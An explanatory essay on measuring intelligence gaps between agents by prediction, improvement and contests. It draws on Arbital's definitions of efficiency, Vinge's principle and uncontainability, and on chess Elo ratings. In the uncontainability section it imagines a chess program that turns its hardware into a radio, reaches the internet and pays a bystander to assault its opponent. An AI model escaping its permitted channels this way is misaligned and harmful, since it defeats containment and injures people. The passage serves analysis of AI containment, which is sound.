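# Measuring intelligence gaps by interaction: prediction, improvement and winning

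## What it means to measure a gap by interaction

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who write about the idea often say that such a system would be to humans roughly what humans are to chimpanzees or gorillas. In *The road to superintelligence*, Chace notes that there are more than eight billion humans and fewer than half a million chimpanzees, and that humans decide what happens to the chimpanzees. By creating superintelligence, he writes, humans are turning themselves into chimpanzees. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Emmons quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the comparison with gorillas. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas happened to start the lineage that led to humans, and he asks how the gorillas feel about it now.

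The comparison suggests that the gap between apes and humans is like the gap between humans and the machine. To check this, one would want a test that an ape, a person and a superintelligence could all take, but no accepted test of that kind exists. AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the likely course of AI, notes that IQ measures cognitive performance and chess ratings measure a narrower slice of it, but that nobody has a general measure "meaningful across the space of possible minds". Its page *The range of human intelligence* uses "performance" for the rough, intuitive spectrum people have in mind when they speak of both animal and superhuman intelligence, and gives it no unit. AI Impacts warns that the page may be out of date, but this point still seems to hold. In June 2026 Hector Zenil of King's College London told the magazine Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence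 in Chatbots* (2026), that researchers still do not agree on definitions of general intelligence and that most tests follow what one would expect from an intelligent human. His team has proposed a test meant to avoid using humans as the standard, and has tried it on language models.

Human IQ tests will not supply the missing measure. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that they assume the test-taker is not just a collection of special tricks for answering IQ questions. That is true of humans and even of apes, but a computer could be just such a collection, earning a respectable score while being nearly useless at everything else. Apes are hard to score for a different reason. Manuel Bohn and his colleagues gave 48 great apes six tasks at ten points over a year and a half, and The Brighter Side of News, in *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*,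 reports that every species had strong and weak performers on every task. The results also did not fit well with a general factor like the one psychologists look for in people. So it is not obvious what an ape's single score would be, let alone how to compare it with a machine's.

Intelligence may not be something a single score can measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe AI research as spread between two views, usually unstated. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is one capacity, measurable across all systems, while pluralists hold that it is many context-dependent capacities that can't be reduced to one measure. Someone who leans towards pluralism can still accept the comparison between humans and apes. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a book that warns against building superintelligence, concedes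 that neither animal nor human intelligence is a single quantity. It still argues that humans outdo chimpanzees so thoroughly that there must be a "clear and qualitative gap" between them.

A relational measure gauges the gap between two agents by how they fare with or against each other, instead of testing each separately and subtracting their scores. The oldest version is the match. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of how researchers assess AI systems, calls this "peer confrontation" and distinguishes it from assessment by human judges and from tests on a fixed set of problems. Matches can show which of two systems is better, and to some extent by how much. Their main problem, according to the survey, is that the result is relative to the opponents. This matters less for measuring a gap than for rating one system in isolation, because a gap is already a relation between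 two agents.

### Four relations

A contest is only one of the ways in which two minds can meet. Four relations matter here, and each has a homely version.

- The weaker party predicts the stronger party's choices. A visitor riding to the airport with a local friend tries to guess at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on.
- The weaker party improves on the stronger party's choices. A kitchen porter tastes the head chef's soup and suggests lemon, and the soup is better for it.
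- The weaker party corrects the stronger party's estimates. A homeowner notices that her builder, who knows far more about houses than she does, always finishes about two weeks after the date he gives, so she adds two weeks to his next one.
- The weaker party beats the stronger one. A teenager takes a set off the best player at the local tennis club.

In every case, success by the weaker party is evidence of a smaller gap, at least in the matter at hand, but failure is harder to interpret. The ride to the airport comes from *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence. The visitor does not know the city and cannot guess the friend's turns, but a driver who turned at random would be just as hard to predict. The sign of the friend's competence is that the visitor can still predict, before getting into the car, that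 they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky later developed this mix of unpredictable steps and a predictable result into a more exact notion, Vingean uncertainty.

The other relations have their own conditions. The porter improves on the chef's choice only if the result is better by the chef's standard, so adding lemon is no improvement if the chef wanted the soup bland. Correcting an estimate requires a fact to check it against, such as the day the builder finished, and an error that repeats. If the builder finished two weeks late on one job and two weeks early on the next, the homeowner would know that his estimates were often wrong but not how to adjust them. A contest needs rules and an agreed way of ending.

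One party can also be ahead on some of the four relations and behind on others. The homeowner can correct the builder's dates, but she could not tell him how to hang a door, and he would beat her in any plastering contest. Someone who measured only the dates would conclude that she was his equal or better.

### Domain, resources and party

We cannot test the claim that people cannot beat computers until we specify the game, how long each side may think, and which people we mean.

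Measuring a gap between two agents starts with choosing a domain, the bounded class of tasks on which they are compared. The definitions in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, from an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, hold "relative to you, within a domain". Its standard example is chess. An ordinary person should assume that a modern chess program will make no mistake which that person could recognise as a mistake, but can't infer from this whether the program could find the airport. Inferences from one kind of task to another are risky for machines in particular. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent IQ score does not justify assuming broad capacity, and that a strange error does not by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence.

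The result also depends on each player's resources, including time, tools and practice. Many game competitions require a program to choose its move within a set time, and *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) points out that results under one limit need not carry over to another. A player who loses every three-minute game might draw when given three days per move. Practice is easy to overlook because it happens before the contest starts.

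The experiment in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) is an example of a fully stated measurement. An AI agent writes a program to play a competitive game and revises it after seeing results. By default, each run gives the agent 128 units for small matches, where it chooses its opponents and studies the replays. Each opponent requested uses one unit. The agent also gets 16 evaluations against the complete pool of opponents, whose ratings stay fixed throughout. The final score is the highest rating from any full evaluation. A reader therefore knows whom the program faced and how much feedback the agent could use. Taking the highest rating may overstate the program's strength, because if ratings vary a little by luck, the best of 16 will tend to be a lucky one.

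People most often leave out the party the AI is compared with. "Humans" can mean a beginner, a world champion, a team with a library, or everyone alive pooling what they know. Arbital's claim about the chess program applies to "you", provided that you are not an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game. The same text also describes efficiency relative to all of humanity across all domains, which it treats as an almost sure sign of superintelligence. Most actual comparisons are with parties near the beginner end of this range. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object that AI is usually measured against individuals although human intelligence is collective. They write in the full article for The Conversation that groups can outperform even their most capable members. Readers who don't share their doubts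 about AI can still accept this point about measurement. A program that defeats one expert may lose to ten who confer, and the two results would not contradict each other.

Comparisons between humans and apes need the same care about who the parties are. When Chace sets eight billion people against half a million chimpanzees, he is comparing whole species, including everything humans have accumulated. A laboratory game may involve just one chimpanzee and one student.

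### Saturation

Suppose Anna plays ten games of chess against Ben and ten against Carl, and wins all twenty. Both men are weaker than Anna, but the results do not show which of them is weaker. Ben may be a strong club player and Carl a beginner. The measure has reached saturation, the point at which it stops distinguishing larger gaps from smaller ones.

Test designers know this effect well, and Hernández-Orallo sets out the curve they use for it. The chance that someone of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

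$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ is how sharply the question separates people whose ability lies near $b$, and $c$ is the chance of getting it right by guessing. With his illustrative values ($a = 1.5$, $b = 3$, $c = 0.1$), a person at ability 3 succeeds 55% of the time and a person at ability 6 succeeds 99% of the time. Another step of the same length, from 6 to 9, adds less than one percentage point. The curve is steep near the question's own difficulty and almost flat far from it. An opponent in a contest plays much the same role as a question in a test, so a match between very unequal players sits on the flat part.

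Longer matches can separate Ben and Carl, but only if at least one of them sometimes beats Anna. Suppose Ben would win one game in a hundred against her and Carl one in ten thousand. Ben would still lose a ten-game match ten to nil about nine times out of ten, and Carl nearly always would. Over a thousand games, Ben should win around ten and Carl most likely none. If neither would ever win, the set-up has to change. Ben and Carl could play each other, or Anna could give up a piece at the start, as chess players have long done to even out unequal games. Hernández-Orallo suggests a similar change for machine contests, giving the standard opponents extra information or better sensors so that they are strong enough to test the entrants.

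Some domains are too simple for the score to measure a gap in intelligence. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* observes that people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly after a little practice. Two perfect players always draw. Yudkowsky accepts in *Superintelligent* that, as a matter of pure logic, even a superintelligence could not win at the game. A trained eight-year-old would draw with it, so the score would be the same however large the gap between them.

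An observer can also saturate, so that players above a certain level look equally good to him. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell their moves apart, so he would predict the same move for either player in a given position, the best one he could find. His predictions would therefore show no gap between the players, though the result of the match might.

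So one relation can still distinguish agents after another no longer does. According to Arbital's rough history of computer chess, programs always won against humans by 2006, so a count of human victories would have stayed at zero after that however much the programs improved. But it says human advice stopped improving a program's play only around 2016. The dates are loose (the text asks for a citation for the second), but if they are roughly right, the improvement relation kept showing a change for about ten years after the winning relation had stopped.

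### Order and size

Two tests apply to any relational measure, in chess or anywhere else: does it give an order, and does it give a size?

A measure gives an order if it shows which of two agents is more capable in the domain and stays consistent as more agents are added. Anna's twenty wins put her above Ben and Carl but leave those two unranked relative to each other. Results can also be intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single ranking then fits all the results, however decisive each one was.

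Measuring the size of a gap requires more than knowing who is ahead. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but we need the runners' times to tell whether the winner led the second runner by more than the second led the third. Likewise, in the ape comparison, if humans reliably beat apes at a task and a machine reliably beats humans at it, we know their order but not the size of either gap. To compare the gaps, we need to measure each in a unit that means the same thing at both ends of the scale.

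Several relations do yield numbers. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to the probability he gives a Kasparov win, which can be 60% or 99%. The homeowner's correction is two weeks, and the visitor's guesses have a success rate. But the success rate depends on the available choices as well as on the gap between the two minds. Random guessing is right a third of the time at a junction with three exits, but a chess position may have thirty or more legal moves, so a random guess there would be right at most one time in thirty. Guessing 40% correctly would therefore be a poor result for turns and a very good one for chess moves.

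## Yudkowsky's definitions of efficiency and unpredictability

Yudkowsky developed his ideas about gaps between minds on linked Arbital pages. Arbital's *By Likes* index lists him as the author of the pages on efficiency, Vinge's principle and cognitive uncontainability. Efficiency is about whether a weaker party can correct or improve on a stronger one, while the other two are about whether the weaker party can foresee what the stronger one will do.

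### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

On Arbital, an agent is efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Yudkowsky then defines efficiency separately for what an agent believes and for what it does:

- An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if, within the domain, you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates.
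- An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much utility or expected utility, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of in the same domain. Utility here is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome.

Yudkowsky illustrates epistemic efficiency with a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It may not know the exact number, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. The superintelligence should have access to any reasoning that led you to expect the overestimate, and would already have corrected for it.

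One way to write the condition uses $\hat{x}$ for the agent's estimate, $x$ for the true value and $I$ for everything you know, including the estimate itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} - x \mid I] = 0$$

The error may be large, but your best guess at it is zero, so you have no correction to offer.

An efficient estimate can therefore be a poor one. Suppose one machine's estimates for stars are as much as 30% high or low, with no pattern that you can find, and another's are always 1% too high. The erratic machine is less accurate but may be efficient relative to you, whereas anyone who notices the other machine's steady 1% error can correct it. The erratic machine stays efficient only while you have no better estimate of your own. If your figure for a star is good to within 2%, and the machine's is 25% higher, you know which way the machine has erred. For this reason, Arbital also requires that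 the agent always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any that a person or a human institution uses. Yudkowsky's closest everyday precedent is the short-term price of a heavily traded share, which can be wrong without anyone being able to say reliably in which direction.

For instrumental efficiency the example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Say someone predicts that it will buy steel from humans, which would yield a billion paperclips, and you notice that mining the ore itself would yield three billion. You can't conclude that the machine will mine, because there may be a better plan that neither of you has thought of. If it is efficient relative to you, though, you can expect one of three things:

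- It will not buy the steel.
- It will buy the steel, because mining has a flaw that you missed.
- It will buy the steel, because buying yields far more paperclips than you worked out.

Yudkowsky usually advises simply saying that the machine wouldn't buy the steel, since mining would make more paperclips. This assumes that the machine can consider at least as wide a range of strategies as people can, and so wouldn't miss one that a person would think of in five minutes.

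Because the definition refers to expected utility, a fair test of efficiency compares what the strategies could be expected to yield when the agent had to choose, rather than how they turned out. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket does better, by luck, than an agent that refuses to buy one, but the refusal was not a mistake, because nobody could have known which ticket would win.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a paperclip maximiser as a time machine connected to an output channel. The machine checks the future that would follow from each possible output, then emits the output that leads to the most paperclips. People who picture the maximiser as a mind may imagine persuading it that humans make valuable trading partners. If they pictured the time machine, they would instead ask whether trade really leads to the most paperclips. The metaphor exaggerates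 what any real system could do, since the time machine could also produce a 4096-bit encryption key at once by looking up which output works. Arbital therefore recommends the metaphor for thinking about which policy an efficient agent would choose, and warns against using it to judge how powerful the agent would be.

The same text contrasts two chess programs. A moderately strong amateur might beat a program from 1985 and notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires. He can find no such habit in a program from 2015, and can explain its moves only by saying that they probably led towards a win. The 2015 program is efficient relative to him, though it may still have habits that a stronger program could detect.

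Yudkowsky uses efficiency to reject the idea that corporations are already superintelligences. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, people can often see a better strategy for achieving a corporation's goals than the one it is following. His evidence on the efficiency page is that a company's share price commonly rises straight after it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake. Many investors had recognised the mistake for years but had no way to profit by correcting it, so it persisted. The price rise shows only what investors believe, so it is evidence of a visible mistake only if they are right. He also argues more generally that if companies were instrumentally efficient, anyone could obtain the best nuclear plant that humans can imagine by paying a company under a well-designed contract, which economic theory does not predict.

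An investor who spots a company's mistake can improve on the company's choices, but he might still be unable to start a rival and drive it out of business.

### A scale of relative ability

Efficiency is one of eight levels of ability that Arbital says an AI can have relative to humans within a domain. Arbital illustrates most of the levels with an example from computer chess.

| Level | What it means | Arbital's example |
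|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its human operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is clearly weaker but finds some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | The AI sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI performs as well as exceptionally able humans | Chess programs just before 1996 |
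| Superhuman | The AI always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to the AI's performance | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is far beyond human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | Speed at arithmetic, and the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | The AI's play is perfect | Draughts programs in 2007 |

The human in the chess examples is a master in 1966 and 1986 but a strong amateur in 1991, and the 1991 program runs on a home computer, so the dates do not track a single widening gap. Arbital also advises against calling any of these levels "human-equivalent", because the phrase suggests a human-like balance of abilities, such as roughly matching a person at both conversation and arithmetic.

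The levels also differ in what they test. The bottom two concern whether the AI ever does something its operators could not do or did not expect. The par-human and superhuman levels concern whether the AI or the human wins, and efficiency concerns whether human advice helps the AI. Optimality compares the AI with the best play the game allows, rather than with humans.

The term "strongly superhuman" covers two different situations. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but arithmetic is simple in principle and their advantage is speed. In Go, the advantage of DeepMind's program AlphaGo came from aspects of the game that people had not understood. Strong players had thought they were one or two stones short of perfect play, a stone being the unit of head start. After games against AlphaGo, they raised that estimate to three or four.

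The levels test different things, so an AI need not reach them in the listed order. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is optimal, and no advice can improve its play, but it is not superhuman because a trained person always draws with it. In snakes and ladders, the players make no choices, so nobody can suggest a better one. Every player is therefore instrumentally efficient relative to every other, even though nobody wins more than a fair share of games.

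The order can also change at the top of the scale. According to Arbital, an AI could be strongly superhuman in a rich domain and still have "strange weak spots" where human masters can see that a move is wrong. For example, a program might beat the world champion in 99 games out of 100 but misplay one rare kind of endgame. The gap measured by results would be enormous, but a master who advised the program only in that endgame would make it stronger, so it is not efficient relative to her.

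On the scale, "efficient" means that human advice adds nothing. The definition of instrumental efficiency is stricter, requiring that the agent's choice always be at least as good as the best one you can think of. Suppose a master overrules a program in 100 positions, and her move is better in three of them and worse in 97. The program plays worse with her help than without it, so her advice adds nothing, but she did find a better move in three positions, which the stricter definition doesn't allow. If she can't tell those three from the rest beforehand, she can't "systematically predict" the program's errors, and it seems fair to call it efficient. If all three come from the same kind of endgame, she can learn to overrule the program only there, and it fails both tests.

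This may account for some of the disagreement between Arbital's statements about chess. The scale puts chess programs as of 2016 at about the efficient level. The efficiency page says that an apparent mistake by a program far stronger than any human player could still be a real one, and that people did not dismiss out of hand the idea that a human had found a better move. A program can stop gaining from advice on average while still making an occasional mistake that a grandmaster can find.

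### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a passage in which Vinge recalls the letter and says that extrapolation breaks down whenever a writer considers an intelligence greater than his own.

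Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns the writer's difficulty into a general claim. Where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent will not be able to predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The argument uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s:

1. Suppose you could tell, in any position, exactly where Deep Blue would move.
2. On your own turn, you could ask where Deep Blue would move in your place, and move there.
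3. You would then make the same moves as Deep Blue and play as well as it does.
4. You do not play as well as Deep Blue, so you cannot predict all its moves.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't rule out predicting most of Deep Blue's moves. Suppose you are right nine times in ten, with your mistakes scattered at random. In a game of 40 moves, you would copy Deep Blue about 36 times, and your chance of copying the whole game correctly would be $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. One of the four or so wrong moves might lose the game. So a person could predict a large majority of a program's moves, many of them obvious recaptures, and still lose to it every time.

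The predictions must also work in the positions you reach yourself. A spectator who has studied a program's favourite opening might name its first fifteen moves, but this will not help him much if his own opponent steers the game into different positions. You must also be able to carry out what you predict. Anyone can do this in chess, but a club tennis player may know that the champion will serve wide to her backhand and still be unable to serve like that herself. Her predictions can be correct without narrowing the gap in playing strength.

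Arbital adds the condition that you predict "without machine aid". An unnamed commenter under the text asks why a person could not work out Deep Blue's exact moves by doing its calculations with pencil and paper. The commenter suggests that Deep Blue and AlphaGo may just be faster than people, so whether they are more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. The commenter argues that if the definition does make them more intelligent, the principle applies to them only when there is a time limit.

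The argument from copying still holds in the pencil-and-paper case. If a program examines a million positions before each move, a person who works through one position a minute without sleeping needs nearly two years to find out what it would play. If her opponent will wait, she can then play that move herself, so she plays as well as she predicts. But the commenter is right about the comparison, because a person with unlimited time and paper is a different player from a person with a chess clock, and only the person with the clock is clearly weaker than the program.

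The principle excludes games that people can already play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a trained child can work out every good move available to any opponent, however intelligent. But a perfect player can open on any of the nine squares, since each leads to a draw with correct play, so the child cannot predict the opening move even though the two players are equally skilled.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

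Failing to predict a player's moves is thus weak evidence of a gap by itself. Vingean uncertainty combines this unpredictability with confidence about the outcome. As you become surer that a program is strong, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they knew what it selected moves for, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

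To separate the two elements, Arbital introduces an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, it is your opponent's turn and you consider three moves possible. You assign a 60% probability to a rook move, 30% to a pawn move and 10% to a knight move that looks pointless. Your beliefs about the result might be as follows.

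| | Chance that Deep Blue wins | Chance that RandomBlue wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 90% | 20% |
| After the rook or pawn move | 89% | 22% |
| After the knight move | 99% | 2% |

The figures are consistent because in each column the chance before the move is the average of the chances after it, weighted by how likely you think each move is. For Deep Blue, $0.9 \times 89\% + 0.1 \times 99\% = 90\%$. For RandomBlue, $0.9 \times 22\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 20\%$.

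RandomBlue starts with a much lower chance of winning because it will keep picking moves like this. If every turn were like this one, it would make about four pointless-looking moves in 40, and you would expect those moves to be as bad as they look.

After the knight move, your expectations shift in opposite directions. Deep Blue chooses a move $z$ only if it calculates that $z$ has a higher expected value than every alternative:

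$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every legal move } y \neq z$$

You thought the knight move was poor, but now you learn that Deep Blue rated it above every other move. The other moves may be worse than you believed, but for the knight move to beat all of them, it is most likely much better than you believed. RandomBlue chose the move without comparing it to others, so its choice gives you no evidence about the move's quality. You therefore still think the move is poor and expect to win sooner.

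You can combine identical forecasts of the moves with opposite forecasts of the result because you can't trace every line of play to the end. Someone who could would know which moves win, and her forecast of the result would follow from her forecast of the moves. You can know that Deep Blue picks good moves without knowing which moves are good.

The rise to 99% also depends on your belief that Deep Blue is close to instrumentally efficient relative to you. If you knew that it handled knights badly in closed positions, an odd knight move in such a position might well be a mistake, and your estimate might not rise at all. Your confidence about the result also depends on the opponent. If two identical copies of Deep Blue played each other, you couldn't predict the moves or the winner, even though both players would be as strong as before.

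A measure of unpredictability that uses only your probabilities for the next move must give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same score, even though in the example Deep Blue nearly always beats you and RandomBlue usually loses. A weak player can also be unpredictable without playing randomly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches a part of the space of strategies that people handle badly. Its choices could surprise us even if it were less competent overall than a human. Arbital suggests interpreting most anecdotes about surprising algorithms this way. A measure of intelligence therefore has to include results. A Vingean measure would record both how often people predict the moves and how well they predict the outcome.

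Knowing the agent's goal helps with this, but Arbital argues that it isn't always necessary. If people found a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes that kept their shape and superconducting cables that carried power with little loss, they could infer that a capable designer had built it, even without knowing what it was for. This evidence comes from examining what an agent has made, without having to predict the agent's moves or compete with it.

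### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot effectively imagine or search through all its options within a domain. In this weak form, the agent can do things that nobody thought of. In the strong form, it also knows facts that people do not, and it can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance.

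The example used is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might not think of bringing cold water from the river and running it over surfaces in the house, but if someone suggests it, he can see why it would work. If someone shows him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, he cannot tell that it is a good plan because he does not know the physics.

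Only the strong form prevents the weaker party from judging a plan after seeing it. A chess amateur who could never have found a grandmaster's sacrifice may follow it easily when someone shows him the next four moves, so he can check the plan even though he couldn't predict it. The man in the eleventh century, by contrast, can judge the air conditioner only by waiting to feel whether the room gets cooler. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that, as a consequence, people may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent could do. Its example is someone in the tenth century trying to set a limit on the technology of the twentieth.

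Neither historical example makes clear what kind of gap it measures. Nobody supposes that people in the eleventh century had much weaker brains than people now, but they lacked the nine hundred years of physics and engineering that followed. A modern repairman of average ability could baffle the best mind of that age with his everyday equipment. Strong uncontainability can therefore come from a difference in knowledge between parties of equal intelligence.

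Whether a program can be contained also depends on how rich its domain is. According to Arbital, superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, and human psychology counts as a rich domain. Noughts and crosses is poor enough that people can contain even a perfect player, but only while the contest stays on the board. Yudkowsky imagines a program that manipulates its own transistors to form a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent in the face. The strategy is far-fetched, but it shows that calling a program containable assumes its only options are the moves in the rules, even though the computer it runs on is also a physical object in the world.

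### Disputes over what efficiency is for

A commenter on the definitions of efficiency disputes their importance, arguing that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. The archived discussion doesn't name the commenter or the person who replies. Being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter in every way, but people who discuss AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In the commenter's view, losing the last human advantage only changes how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. It doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or a system's economic value. The commenter calls efficiency "a sufficient condition for lots of interesting phenomena" but says it is necessary for almost nothing.

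The objection also applies to corporations. The commenter accepts that a corporation may not be a superintelligence by this definition, but doubts that this matters to people who use the comparison. Those people might reasonably ask how to make organisations pursue good ends, and many of the answers could carry over to AI.

The reply gives four reasons for keeping the concept. First, efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power. Second, it provides a short answer to claims that a highly capable AI will pursue a goal in one way when a human can see a better way. Third, it has precedents in market prices and in games. Fourth, it distinguishes superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. The reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would support their conclusion.

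There is little left to dispute in the logic, since Arbital itself calls efficiency relative to human civilisation a sufficient condition, "though not necessary", for an AI to use any tactic that a human can think of. An AI could well find the one tactic that matters in a given case and still miss others. The reply seems to make one mistake, in saying that an AI that is not efficient at chess cannot play superhuman chess. That contradicts the scale, on which an AI can be strongly superhuman and still make mistakes that human masters can see.

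The commenter's remark about usefulness matters most for measuring gaps. Efficiency marks the point at which people can no longer usefully correct or advise a machine, which helps in deciding whether they should still check its work. But human advice cannot measure the differences between machines beyond that threshold.

Another unnamed commenter offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at all tasks. It has two premises:

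1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because if it knew of a bias, it would correct it.
2. Predicting the errors that remain in one's own predictions is a task, and superintelligences are by definition better at it than humans.

Suppose, then, that a superintelligence has some remaining error that humans can predict. By the second premise, it can predict the error too. By the first, it would already have corrected it. So no such error can exist. (The comment's last line concludes that a superintelligence cannot be "efficient", which must be a slip for "inefficient".)

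The proof's weak step is from "better than humans" to "able to predict whatever humans can predict". Suppose a machine has 100 biases and finds 95 of them by itself, while a human examiner finds only three. The machine is far better at the task, but if one of the examiner's three is among the five that the machine missed, she can predict an error that it cannot. The proof needs the stronger premise that the machine can predict every error of its own that any human can predict. Efficiency follows almost at once from this premise, which is nearly the definition of epistemic efficiency. The definition of superintelligence does not imply this premise. Arbital's version requires higher performance than any human on every cognitive problem, which the machine in the example could satisfy, and the looser version, which covers "nearly all" tasks, could leave out predicting one's own errors.

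A better defence would be Yudkowsky's argument about the star, that the superintelligence can use any reasoning a human could. This works well when both sides have the same evidence, but it does not cover a person who knows how many coins are in her pocket while the machine has to guess. It also assumes that the machine has time to go through the reasoning.

The first premise may also be false. People who know they always underestimate how long packing takes often keep underestimating it. Similarly, an AI could have one part that detects a bias and another that produces the estimates, with no reliable connection between them.

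Finally, the proof covers only predictions, but efficiency at all tasks would also have to include choosing strategies. One could try to extend the proof by treating "this is the best plan" as another prediction. The machine would then need to have considered every plan a human might suggest, because it can't correct its valuation of a plan it never thought of.

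## Chess: rating differences and piece odds

Chess can measure the gap between two players in two ways. When they start with equal pieces, the Elo rating system converts their results into a difference in points. When the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, the gap is the number of pieces they must give up to make the games even. Both methods measure only who wins, so they don't show whether the weaker player could predict the stronger one's moves or improve on them.

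### Elo differences

The Elo system predicts a player's expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts as one, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. If $D$ is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Dividing $E$ by $1-E$ gives the odds, which come to $10^{D/400}$. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Three examples show the formula at different distances:

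- A player who expects to score 40% has odds of two to three. Since $400 \log_{10}(2/3) \approx -70$, he is 70 points weaker than his opponent.
- A median club player, at about 1000, is 1,850 points below Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at 2850. $10^{4.625}$ is about 42,000, so the club player's expected score is about 0.00002, or one win (or two draws) in 42,000 games.
- Carlsen at 2850 is 770 points below an engine, or chess program, at 3620. $10^{1.925}$ is about 84, so his expected score is about 0.012, or one point in 85 games.

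Carlsen's rating has fallen from 2850. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists him at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, since November 2010. He is still the world's number one, but Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are only 12 points behind, so each would be expected to score about 48% against him.

The engine example is much less reliable than the other two, because it subtracts a rating on one list from a rating on another. Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would change none of that list's predictions. An engine's rating reflects its results against other engines, and nobody has calibrated the current engine lists to human ratings. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports Stockfish 18, one of the strongest engines, at 4093 on a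 list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and at 3829 on a list for another shuffled variant. The margins of error are only nine and five points, so Stockfish's strength relative to its rivals on each list is measured precisely, but the two ratings are 264 points apart. Carlsen, rated 2804, would be expected to score six points in 10,000 games against Stockfish using the first rating and 27 using the second. Banks strongly advises looking at other lists as well.

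Moving a whole list up or down would not always fix the problem, because lists can also disagree about the rating gaps between engines. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess engines, compares two lists that roughly agree near 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur strength. He attributes the difference to the lists' use of different statistical programs. He suspects that the human scale lies somewhere between the two lists, and asks other strong players for their opinion.

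### Chains of players, and draws

A match between a club player and Carlsen would be saturated, because Carlsen would win almost every game, but rating systems can measure the gap through a chain of intermediate players. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, which an ordinary number of games can confirm. A player at 1100 is expected to score 64% against one at 1000, a player at 1200 to score 64% against one at 1100, and so on, for 18.5 steps from 1000 to 2850. The odds at each step are about 1.778 to one, so the implied odds across the whole chain are $1.778^{18.5}$, or about 42,000 to one.

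This calculation assumes that odds multiply along the chain. That is an empirical regularity, and it fails when results are intransitive, as they can be in computer Go. Hardly anyone checks it for very large rating gaps, where something other than chess skill might decide the rare upset. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal calculates an amateur's chance of beating Carlsen as 1 in 24,000, then remarks that it would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

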